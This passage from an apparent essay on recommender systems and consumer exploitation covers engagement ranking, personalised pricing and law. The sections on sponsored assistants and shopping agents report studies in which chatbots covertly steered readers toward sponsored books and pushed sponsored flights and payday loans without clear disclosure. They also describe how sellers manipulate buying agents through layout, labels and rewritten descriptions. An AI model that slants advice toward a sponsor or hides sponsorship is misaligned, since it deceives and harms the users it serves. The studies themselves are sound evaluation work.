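In the model, the clips are independent draws from one distribution, so the tenth is as good on average as the first. System 2 loses interest all at once, although Kleinberg and colleagues get similar behaviour from a version in which its interest fades gradually. Past viewing doesn't strengthen future cravings, so the model omits an important part of addiction. A real platform has many users with different limits, so overall it might lose them slowly, whereas the loss in the model is sudden.

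The model also assumes that the user correctly estimates how much she gains from opening the app. She therefore stays away whenever she would lose on average. With $p = 0.9$ in the original example, a session would average 14 clips and leave her 4 worse off, so she never starts one. Someone who thought she could stop after five clips would keep coming back and lose an average of 4 each time.

There is some evidence that people do misjudge this. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports two large randomised experiments, run before the 2020 US election, that compared people who left a platform for six weeks with people who left for one. Those who stayed off longer scored better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. If everyone estimated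 correctly, as in the model, leaving should make users worse off. But these effects are very small, and people use Facebook for reasons other than improving their mood, such as keeping up with relatives.

The model's most debatable assumption is that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues point out in *Human bias in algorithm design* that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow ones. They call the watch list a record of "shoulds" and the streaming a record of "wants", and concede that people enjoy many of the lowbrow recommendations at the time. The model counts that enjoyment only if system 2 shares it. Someone who doesn't regret an evening of silly videos could reasonably object to an engineer counting it as a loss.

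### The Twitter audit

In early 2023, Twitter users could choose between a timeline ranked by predicted engagement and one showing the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, used the two timelines to compare what the algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. The audit predates Twitter's renaming to X and X's current system, so its results apply to an algorithm that no longer exists.

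During two weeks in February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from each timeline. They then rated the tweets in random order, reporting what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged how far left or right it was and whether it was hostile to the party they opposed, which the researchers call the out-group.

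The table shows the average difference between the engagement timeline and the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological timeline's ratings.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the out-group after reading | −0.17 |
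| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Both timelines reflect whom the user follows, so a taste for angry accounts can't explain the differences. A user might still prefer the angrier tweets from those accounts, so Milli and colleagues also asked users about each tweet. Twitter's tests had found that the engagement timeline kept people on the site longer, but users in the study wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline.

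Across all tweets, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the chronological ones. Reading the algorithm's choices also made people a little happier, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. So the audit doesn't support a general claim that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want, and if Twitter's ranking did this, it was mostly with political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a third timeline by taking the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement one. But this was mostly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents and tweets attacking the user's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

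This may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if there had been more of them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed contained much less hostility to the out-group, without increasing the share of tweets from the user's own side. But that version doesn't follow stated preferences alone, because the researchers decided that less hostility was better.

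A newer study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), found a wider gap between engagement and stated preferences. Young adults arranged news posts in the order they wanted, and the resulting feeds were less similar to an engagement-maximising feed than randomly shuffled feeds were. The engagement feed also put less weight on trustworthiness near the top. Ranking by stated preferences seemed to broaden the range of viewpoints, in contrast to the Twitter result. However, 30% of the people interviewed were political independents, who have no opposing party to screen out.

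### Field experiments since then

The audit compared tweets at one moment and didn't track how the timelines affected people. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 82% of those moved to the algorithmic one used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. The move also shifted their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. It had no significant effect on their well-being or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other one.

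So the algorithm increased use without detectably changing how users felt about their lives. This result is consistent with either half of the table above if one app's effect on overall life satisfaction is too small to measure in seven weeks.

Moving people in the other direction, from the algorithm to the chronological feed, did not significantly change their views. Gauthier and colleagues trace this to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after switching it off. A chronological feed therefore isn't a neutral baseline for anyone who has used the algorithm. Milli and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their audit, where it would tend to make the two timelines look more alike.

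People may not choose whom to follow very carefully. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026) described a five-week experiment with more than 3,000 US Facebook users and concluded that people accumulate the news outlets they follow largely passively. If that is also true on X, the accounts people follow reflect deliberate choice less than the audit assumed.

Researchers can avoid both problems by building the feeds themselves. A team led by William Brady did this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write ranking algorithms. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the team randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The engagement-based feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than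 a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly.

The third feed ranked very frequent posters and toxic posts lower. After the election, people assigned to it enjoyed Bluesky more than people on the engagement feed did. This is close to a direct test of whether engagement ranking maximises enjoyment, and in this case it did not. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and the weeks after that election were unusual for them.

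Hostile posts can also affect how people feel about the other party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment on X in which a browser extension moved such posts up or down in 1,256 users' feeds for a week. The ranking directly affected political hostility, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect from switching on X's whole algorithm a year earlier. The two results are compatible, since the whole algorithm changes many things about a feed and may alter the amount of hostility less than the extension did.

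Engagement ranking may favour such posts because anger makes people reply. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes research in which X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with users' self-reported values. Replies made up less than 7% of interactions, but each counted for much more than a like. With the weights X published in August 2026, 7 replies would contribute 35 points and 93 likes about 47. A few irritated replies could therefore affect a ranking almost as much as all the likes.

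### Automatic behaviour in the training data

If people are more biased when they act without thinking, a recommender trained on quick reactions should be more biased than one trained on careful choices. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this by asking 981 people to pick four films from 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. The researchers told some participants that they had five minutes and that this wasn't much time, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and a slow clock.

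Participants picked about 18% of the films recommended by people unlike themselves. In the unhurried group, the rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when the name suggested someone of their own race and gender, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the rushed group, it was 3.1 points higher. Since the names were random, they carried no information about the films.

Agan and colleagues then trained one recommender on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same new users. The recommender trained on rushed choices ranked films from the user's own group 2.7 places higher on average than other films. The one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about 1 place higher.

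A small bias in choices can become a large one in a ranking. If the predicted rates for 42 films are spread evenly between 17% and 19%, an advantage of one percentage point moves a film past about half of the others. Users with no bias of their own get the biased list too, because the recommender learns from everyone.

The evidence from a second experiment, with 753 white men, is weaker. Their choices showed no significant bias in either condition, yet recommenders trained on those choices still favoured the men's own group, by 3.3 places after rushed choices and 1.9 after unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues take this as a sign that algorithms can reveal a bias too faint to detect in the raw choices. The recommenders may instead have learned a chance pattern in this sample and applied it consistently. Training them on new samples would show which explanation is right. Agan (2025) has registered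 a further online experiment on the same idea.

The same researchers carried out the Facebook audit described earlier, in which the News Feed favoured friends of the user's own race or religion and the friend suggestions did not. Among posts that users said they wanted equally, the feed placed those from their own group 1.19 places higher in the US and 1.11 places higher in India. For 104 of the US users, Agan and colleagues also recorded recent reactions and comments. Posts from the user's own group made up about 45% of the posts people most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten posts in the feed and 60% of the last ten posts they had reacted to. Relative to what people wanted, posts from other groups were therefore under-represented at the top of the feed, and more so among the posts people reacted to.

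Position bias also affects reactions like these. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), 585 people viewed versions of a Reddit feed in which the same post appeared at different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of engagement by about 40% but didn't change people's opinion of its quality, relevance or trustworthiness.

Milli and colleagues note that their political results contrast with the Facebook ones. Following stated preferences would have shown Facebook users fewer posts by people of their own race or religion, but it showed Twitter users more posts from their own party. People may favour their own party on reflection as well as on impulse, in which case slowing them down wouldn't remove the bias. Agan and colleagues' theory covers only the additional bias that comes from choosing quickly.

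### When personalisation helps

Most of this evidence comes from social media, where people spend time rather than money. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024), a large study of online shopping, found that personalised rankings left customers better off. In a randomised experiment, a large retailer replaced a list of bestsellers, the same for everyone, with a list tailored to each customer. Customers who saw the tailored list searched more and bought more.

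Those figures measure engagement, so they don't show whether customers were better off. To find out what customers gained, Donnelly and colleagues fitted a model of how people search and how the retailer ranks its products. They found that the retailer gave some weight to profit, which by itself would pull the ranking away from what suits customers. Even so, according to *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, the tailored lists substantially increased consumer surplus, the gap between what a purchase is worth to someone and what she pays for it. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that a retailer may serve its customers well to keep them, which would limit how far it exploits them.

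Uğurel and Yabe (2026) note in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* that the gains were uneven across customers. The comparison was also with a bestseller list, which ignores individual taste, so it doesn't show how the retailer's ranking would compare with one designed only to benefit customers.

A deeper problem is that the model estimates what products are worth to people from what they search for and buy. If the gardener buys the £30 kit because a decoy made it look like a bargain, the model takes the purchase as evidence that she valued the kit at £30 or more. If personalised lists also led to more purchases that customers later regret, the estimated gain would be too high. The retailer could check this by comparing how often customers in each group return what they bought, or by asking them a month later whether they would buy it again.

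## How can sellers and platforms exploit users' limitations?

The earlier claim that the card lobby insisted on "cash discount" rather than "credit surcharge" comes from a 1986 article by Tversky and Kahneman that Cailloux and Destercke quote. An example with prices shows what card companies gain from the wording.

Suppose a wheelbarrow costs £100 in cash and £103 by card. If the tag reads "£103, £3 off for cash", a customer who pays by card passes up a small gain. If it reads "£100, £3 extra for cards", she accepts a small loss, which most people mind more than a missed gain. Card companies therefore do better with the first tag, although she pays £103 under both.

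A protective recommender would show the total price of the wheelbarrow for each payment method: £100 in cash, £103 by card, or £101.97 with a card that gives back 1%. It should also mention what the card offers for the extra money, such as a refund if the wheelbarrow never arrives. If 60 in 100 customers pay by card when the £3 difference is called a cash discount, but only 40 do when it is called a card surcharge, the wording changes how 20 of them pay. The sales figures don't show which wording misled them. Someone who values the card's protection at £5 makes a mistake if she pays cash to avoid the surcharge.

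Exploitation here means profiting from a person's predictable error at her expense. The card company exploits customers who would have paid cash if they had compared the totals and considered what the card offers. It doesn't exploit a customer who makes that comparison and decides the card is worth £3 to her.

Ordinary persuasion doesn't depend on the buyer making a mistake. A shop assistant who tells the gardener that a steel wheelbarrow outlasts a plastic one wants to make a sale, but if the claim is true and she cares about durability, she has a good reason to buy. A rough test is whether she would still buy at the same price after someone pointed out any mistake she was making. The seller's intent doesn't matter here, because a model trained on sales can find a profitable error without anyone at the company knowing.

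Some systems may change what a person wants. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, describe manipulation as deliberately changing someone's preferences without her permission, whether or not she notices. A seller can also exploit a person without changing her preferences, by taking advantage of the tastes and errors she already has.

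### Learning each person's errors

An online shop can choose different wording for each customer, which a shop with printed tags can't do. Its model might learn that one customer responds to "only 3 left" and another to a crossed-out price. Engineers don't have to label either response as a weakness, because the model uses the messages as inputs to predict purchases.

The simulated video site described earlier lets us compare what a platform gains from such knowledge with what a viewer loses. In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, a finished video is worth $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$ to the viewer, where $\Delta_R$ is its distance from her tastes. Doing something else is worth 0. The two videos in this table are invented.

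| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_R^2$ (tastes) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| $\Delta_p^2$ (weaknesses) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Chance that she finishes it | 58% | 78% |
| Value to her of watching it | +5 | −10 |

A system built to get viewers to finish videos will show her B. In the simulation, the system chooses from 1,000 new videos each day. It generates 1,000 possible viewers, gives more weight to those who would have behaved as the real viewer has so far, and picks the video she is most likely to finish.

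Gorman and Armstrong compared four versions, averaging the results over 150 viewers. The version that started with no information about the viewer had a completion rate below 40% at first and improved as it learned. The version that had information about both the viewer's tastes and weaknesses reached the 77% reported earlier. The two versions that had information about only one of these performed equally well, with results in between.

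They tied because tastes and weaknesses count equally in the formula, so knowing either removes the same amount of uncertainty about what she will watch. If tricks had a stronger effect than tastes, knowing her weaknesses would be more profitable. We therefore can't learn from the simulation which kind of knowledge is worth more to a real site, but it shows how a site could earn as much from one as from the other.

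The version given the viewer's tastes at first recommends videos that suit her better, then harms her more as it learns her weaknesses. The version given her weaknesses at first exploits them as much as it can, then harms her less as it learns her tastes. Under both, her outcome approaches the −2.4 reported earlier for the version given everything from the start.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for a system to know people's irrationalities than their values. This holds in the early stages of their simulation of a video recommender. But the advantage of starting with knowledge of the user's tastes fades, because every version of the system still aims to get her to finish videos. In the long run, the system's goal seems to matter more than what it knew at first.

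The size of the harm also depends on what else the viewer could do with her time. If her alternative were worth 5 points less, the system with complete information would leave her better off on average, even though it would pick the same videos. She also comes back every day no matter how badly the site serves her, whereas a real viewer might leave.

### When a personal price helps

Sellers can use the same kind of knowledge to set prices. In *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023) compare markets where everyone gets the same offer with markets where algorithms vary the price or the product. They conclude that this variation generally benefits customers who are well informed and rational, but often harms those who are not.

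For example, the seed shop has a growing kit that costs £10 to supply. If it has to charge everyone the same price, it earns most by charging £20. With a good enough model of its customers, it can charge each one £1 less than the most they would pay. A customer's gain is what the kit is really worth to them minus what they pay, or zero if they don't buy it.

| Customer | True value | Would pay | Gain at £20 | Personal price | Gain at that price |
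|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight typical customers (each) | £20 | £20 | £0 | £19 | £1 |
| A keen grower | £30 | £30 | £10 | £29 | £1 |
| Someone with less use for it | £14 | £14 | £0 | £13 | £1 |
| Someone who expects too big a harvest | £20 | £30 | £0 | £29 | −£9 |
| Someone who expects too small a harvest | £20 | £14 | £0 | £13 | £7 |
| Someone who doesn't realise her garden is too dark | £2 | £14 | £0 | £13 | −£11 |

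The first three rows describe customers who know what the kit is worth to them. Personal prices leave their total gain at £10 but spread it more evenly, and someone to whom the kit wasn't worth £20 now gets one. If the shop charged each customer the most they would pay, they would gain nothing.

The single price of £20 protected the customer who expects too big a harvest, because the shop couldn't raise it without losing the typical customers. With personal prices, the shop can charge him more. The customer with the dark garden used to find the kit too expensive, but now the shop sells her one even though it is worth less than it cost to supply. Overall, the customers go from a gain of £10 to a loss of £3, while the shop's profit rises from £100 to £119.

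Personalized prices can also help people who make mistakes. The customer who underestimates how much he will harvest gains the most, because the shop offers him a lower price in response to his low expectations.

The shop can't tell the keen grower from the optimist in its sales data. Both would pay £30, so the model treats them alike. In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), Bar-Gill says the harm is much larger when someone pays more because of a stronger bias than because she is richer or likes the product more. Both customers lose £9 compared with the uniform price, but only the optimist pays more than the kit is worth to him.

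An algorithm can also vary which products people see. Bar-Gill and colleagues welcome an algorithm that tells a person with diabetes about a health product suited to her condition. But the same ability to identify individuals lets a seller find people who will buy useless baldness cures or pointless insurance.

Most earlier work on algorithmic harm to consumers was about discrimination by race and sex. Bar-Gill and colleagues think that algorithms will often reduce such discrimination in consumer markets, and that policymakers should focus more on discrimination against uninformed or biased customers. They also write, in the abstract of the final article, that this harm can fall disproportionately on women and people of colour. The two claims are compatible because a seller that can estimate each person's knowledge has less need to use race as a rough guide, but a group with less access to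 information could still pay more.

They identify when customers lose, but not how many sellers set prices this way. Competition would limit the damage if customers compared prices, since a rival could offer the optimist the same kit for £15. Software that compares prices or shops for people could help, but Bar-Gill and colleagues doubt that it would remove the harm, because sellers have structural advantages over buyers. In a later book, *Algorithmic Harm*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2025) extend the concern to investors, workers and people taking part in politics.

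### Assistants that work for a sponsor

A shopping chatbot can protect or exploit its users. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, after Google had put them in its AI-generated search summaries. A company that sells ads has a reason to slant its chatbot's answers as well as to show ads next to them. An assistant without sponsors would need other income, perhaps from users willing to pay for unbiased rankings.

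In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far a slanted assistant can shift people's choices. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading language models. They randomly designated a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

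| How the system promoted sponsored books | Picked a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

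Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Most participants noticed no bias and scored zero. Even with the warning and the labels, more than half picked a sponsored book. The 5.7-point difference from the unlabelled version wasn't statistically significant, but the margin of error allows for a reduction of about 12 points.

The models rarely lied. They praised the sponsored books, matched them to what the reader had said, and described the others briefly or with reservations. They gave sponsored books 67 more words on average. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the models expressed more reservations about the other books and described them less enthusiastically, although the experiment didn't vary these tactics separately.

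Whether this was exploitation depends on whether readers ended up with worse books. Salvi and colleagues offered each person $1 instead of the book they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 1 point in the search group. Salvi and colleagues take these small drops as evidence that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people.

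That seems too generous to the chatbot. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment could easily miss a difference of 5 or 6 points. The first offer also came while people still believed what the chatbot had told them, so it was a better measure of their conviction than of how well the books suited them. But the sponsorship probably did little harm here, because the chatbot's catalogue search returned the five closest matches to a request and marked one at random as sponsored, so the sponsored book was usually a reasonable suggestion. Real sponsorship isn't assigned at random, and sellers whose products would lose a fair comparison may have the most to gain from paying for it.

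*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier evaluation in which a travel assistant has a sponsorship agreement with certain airlines. A user wants to fly to Mumbai, and the assistant can offer a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule for $500–700. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. When the user had already asked to book the cheaper flight, the models still brought up the sponsored one 42% of the time, and in 72% of those cases they didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship.

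In another test, the operator told the assistant to promote payday lenders, and a user in financial distress asked for help. The ten open models promoted such a loan in 958 of 1,000 trials, and two older OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues counted promotions by searching the replies for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan". This method can also count warnings against the loans, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this rarely happened.

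The flight problem had a simple remedy. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, and the OpenAI models' rate fell from 53% to zero. Like the cash and card totals, a table puts both prices in the same terms. But the user has to think to ask for one, and it is less help to someone in debt, who may need to hear about alternatives to a payday loan more than she needs a comparison of lenders.

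These tests used no human customers, and small technical choices greatly affected the results. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the model classifying the answers ran out of space before it gave a classification, and the measured sponsored rate was 4.7%. Someone auditing a commercial assistant could wrongly clear it by making the same kind of mistake.

### Agents that choose for the user

If a software agent does the buying, sellers can target its errors. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, and asked three models from 2025 to buy something that would suit a typical person.

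All three models favoured the top row, but they differed in which columns they favoured. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up from the bottom row offset roughly a doubling of its price. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and the effect remained when they received the products as a plain list of data instead of a web page.

The next table shows how labels changed the probability of buying a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

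| Model | With a "Sponsored" label | With an "Overall Pick" label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

The agents slightly penalized sponsored products. But they trusted the shop's own "Overall Pick" endorsement, so a shop could profit by giving that label to whichever products earn it the most. A careful human might make the same mistake, since the label looks like information about quality.

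Sellers can also rewrite their descriptions to appeal to agents. Allouah and colleagues gave a second model the sales figures and asked it to improve one product's description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying model. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, while the most successful one added 23.6 points. Some rewrites may have described the product better, which would be ordinary persuasion rather than exploitation. The experiment can't distinguish the two because the agent wasn't buying for a particular person.

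These figures will soon be out of date. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row instead of the bottom, so a seller who had adapted to the old version would have had to start again. Users would have had no warning that their agent was making different mistakes.

An assistant can also steer a user through its choice of questions. Suppose the sponsored kit has the longest flowering season and the highest price. If the assistant asks the gardener how long she wants flowers but never asks about her budget, it can recommend the kit as the best match for her answers. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this kind of steering with synthetic shoppers and no human participants, so it can show how the steering would work but not how often it would influence real people.

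### What the law covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans two practices close to exploitation as defined here. One is using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour. The other is exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

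An assistant that promotes payday loans to people in financial distress might fall under the second ban. Charging an optimistic gardener £9 too much for a kit probably wouldn't fall under either ban. Many people trust the top of a list, and this habit doesn't come from age, disability or poverty. A ranking model that has learned to raise profits through it may not be using a deceptive technique. The Act's preamble also says that common and lawful commercial practices such as advertising don't in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

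Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms more directly, by forbidding them to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't apply to practices already covered by EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection, and those laws cover much of online selling. A shop that sells only its own seeds isn't a platform under the Act, because it doesn't publish other people's content or offers. The unfair-practices rules do apply to such a shop, but their usual test is how an average, reasonably observant consumer would react, so they are awkward to apply to an algorithm that targets one person's unusual weakness.

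Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have for changing them. A user can learn that the platform ranks posts by predicted replies, but not whether that ranking is good for her. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Choosing that version makes it harder for the platform to target a user's personal weaknesses. The platform can still put the most expensive kit at the top of everyone's list, and none of the three articles requires a recommendation to serve the user's interests.

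The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. Its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the Act imposes no duties yet.

New York has gone furthest among US states in regulating personal prices. Its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which it began enforcing in November 2025, requires most businesses that use a customer's personal data to set her price algorithmically to say so next to the price. EU consumer law already requires a similar notice for online sales. The New York law doesn't limit the price or require the seller to reveal whether other people pay less, and it doesn't cover rankings. The optimist would learn that an algorithm had set his price at £29, but not that it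 had done so because he expected too big a harvest.

Bar-Gill and colleagues propose a stricter rule that would limit how much worse an algorithm may treat uninformed or biased customers than informed and rational ones. To enforce it, a regulator would need to know which customers are making mistakes. It could give a sample of customers better information and see whether they would still pay the same price, but it would have to repeat the experiment for each kind of product and each kind of mistake.

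## By what standard can a recommendation be better than the user's own choice?

A regulator who wants to protect customers from their mistakes has to decide what counts as a mistake, and so does the designer of a protective recommender. The designer can't avoid that decision by giving people what they would have chosen anyway. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a well-known example from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", changes in presentation that steer people without removing options. Customers in a cafeteria take more of whatever is displayed prominently. The director can't offer them what they would choose on their own, because their choices depend on where she puts the food. The designer of a recommender is in the same position, because every ranked list has to put something first.

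The designer could judge recommendations by an outside norm, by rules of consistency, by the preferences the user would have after careful thought, or by the preferences she would like to have. To compare these standards, suppose the gardener has bought a mower, a bench and some tools on the seed shop's credit card this year. She is now looking at a £600 greenhouse.

| Option | When she gets it | Payments | Total cost |
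|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's card | Now | £57 a month for a year | £684 |
| Credit union loan | Now | £52 a month for a year | £624 |
| Saving first | In a year | £50 a month for a year | £600 |
| Doing without | Never | None | £0 |

The two loans differ only in price. A descriptive recommender would put the greenhouse at the top of her page with the shop's card already selected, because she has paid for everything else with that card.

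### Outside norms

An adviser who wanted to keep the gardener out of debt would tell her to save up before buying the greenhouse. But if the adviser counted only money, it would be better still for her not to buy the greenhouse, or anything else, ever again. An adviser concerned with her health might want her to have the greenhouse now because she would eat more vegetables. Someone has to choose the standard and decide how much it counts against everything else in her life.

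Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, raise this problem for retirement saving, where "save more" looks about as safe as any norm. In a representative survey, more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more. Employers can raise saving by enrolling workers in a pension plan unless they opt out. But a worker who funds the extra saving with credit card debt, or by visiting her ageing parents less often, may be worse off, and someone about to be evicted probably needs to save less.

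People who want help with saving don't all want the same thing. In the first trial of Save More Tomorrow, a scheme that lets workers commit part of their future pay rises to a pension, 286 of the 315 employees approached agreed to talk to a financial consultant. Of those, 28% raised their contributions at once, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise, and 16% chose not to raise them.

An outside norm is easiest to defend when nearly everyone accepts it for the choice at hand. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy suppliers that sell the same product under different tariffs. People often fail to pick the cheapest, and it is reasonable to call this a mistake because the tariffs can be ranked by price, whatever anyone's tastes. The gardener's choice between two loans is similar. Her decision about whether to wait a year for a greenhouse is different, because prices can't settle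 what a summer of tomatoes is worth to her.

### Consistency rules

The rules of consistency apply to how a person's preferences fit together, so an adviser can use them without having a view about debt or health. Three of them matter most here:

- **Dominance.** If one option is at least as good in every respect and better in one, she shouldn't choose the other. This rules out the shop's card, since the credit union supplies the same greenhouse on the same day for £60 less.
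- **Transitivity.** Suppose she prefers card A to card B for its lower fee, B to C for its longer interest-free period, and C to A for its cashback. If she pays £5 each time she switches to a card she prefers, three switches will bring her back to where she started with £15 less.
- **Indifference to wording.** If she accepts the shop's card at "about £13 a week" but refuses it at "£684 in total", at least one of her answers has to change.

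Only dominance identifies an option to avoid. The other two rules show that something is wrong with a set of preferences, but not which preference to give up. The gardener would be consistent if she either refused the card under both descriptions or accepted it under both. She cannot use any of the rules to decide whether to borrow from the credit union, save first or do without.

Infante and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and some money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others, who had been given the same mug and could sell it back, valued it at $7.12. Being told you own a mug is hardly a reason to value it twice as much. But that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

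Another example is the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between imaginary gambles. In the first choice, Gamble 1 pays \$500,000 for certain, while Gamble 2 pays \$2,500,000 with probability 0.1, \$500,000 with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. In the second choice, Gamble 3 pays \$500,000 with probability 0.11, and Gamble 4 pays \$2,500,000 with probability 0.1. Many people prefer Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. Write $a$ for the utility of \$500,000 and $b$ for that of \$2,500,000, and let winning nothing be worth 0. Preferring Gamble 1 then means

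$$a > 0.1b + 0.89a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 0.11a > 0.1b,$$

while preferring Gamble 4 means $0.1b > 0.11a$. No values of $a$ and $b$ satisfy both, so expected utility theory rejects the combination. It accepts Gambles 1 and 3 together, or 2 and 4 together, and has no view about which pair is better. This is the problem on which Leonard Savage changed his mind, and he could have made his preferences consistent by changing either answer.

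The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel have proposed that an adviser could instead use only the rankings that stay the same under every irrelevant change in how the options are described. A student whose two valuations matched the medians would choose the mug over $2, and $8 over the mug, however the experimenters put the question. But she would refuse $5 for a mug she already owned, and take the $5 if offered a choice between the money and a mug. The proposal therefore leaves the mug and $5 unranked, so the adviser avoids an arbitrary decision but can't recommend either one.

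*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the difficulty to a conflict between two principles. One is that what is good for a person shouldn't depend on irrelevant features of the context. The other is consumer sovereignty, roughly the idea that her own choices settle what is good for her. The two conflict because her choices vary with such features. An economist therefore has to decide which principle to rely on, and the paper groups the main approaches by that decision.

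### Must a rational person be able to rank everything?

Expected utility theory usually includes completeness among its rules. If rationality required completeness, a person who couldn't rank two options would be making a kind of mistake, and a recommender that ranked them for her would be correcting it.

The economist Michael Mandler disputed this in a 2001 essay, which Cailloux and Destercke cite in their discussion of the usual axioms. He argued that rationality implies completeness or transitivity, depending on what "preference" means, but not both. If preferring something means choosing it, completeness follows almost automatically, because anyone who has to choose will end up with one option or the other, but there is little reason to expect their choices to be transitive. If preferring something means judging it better for oneself, transitivity is plausible, but a person need not have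 a judgement about every pair.

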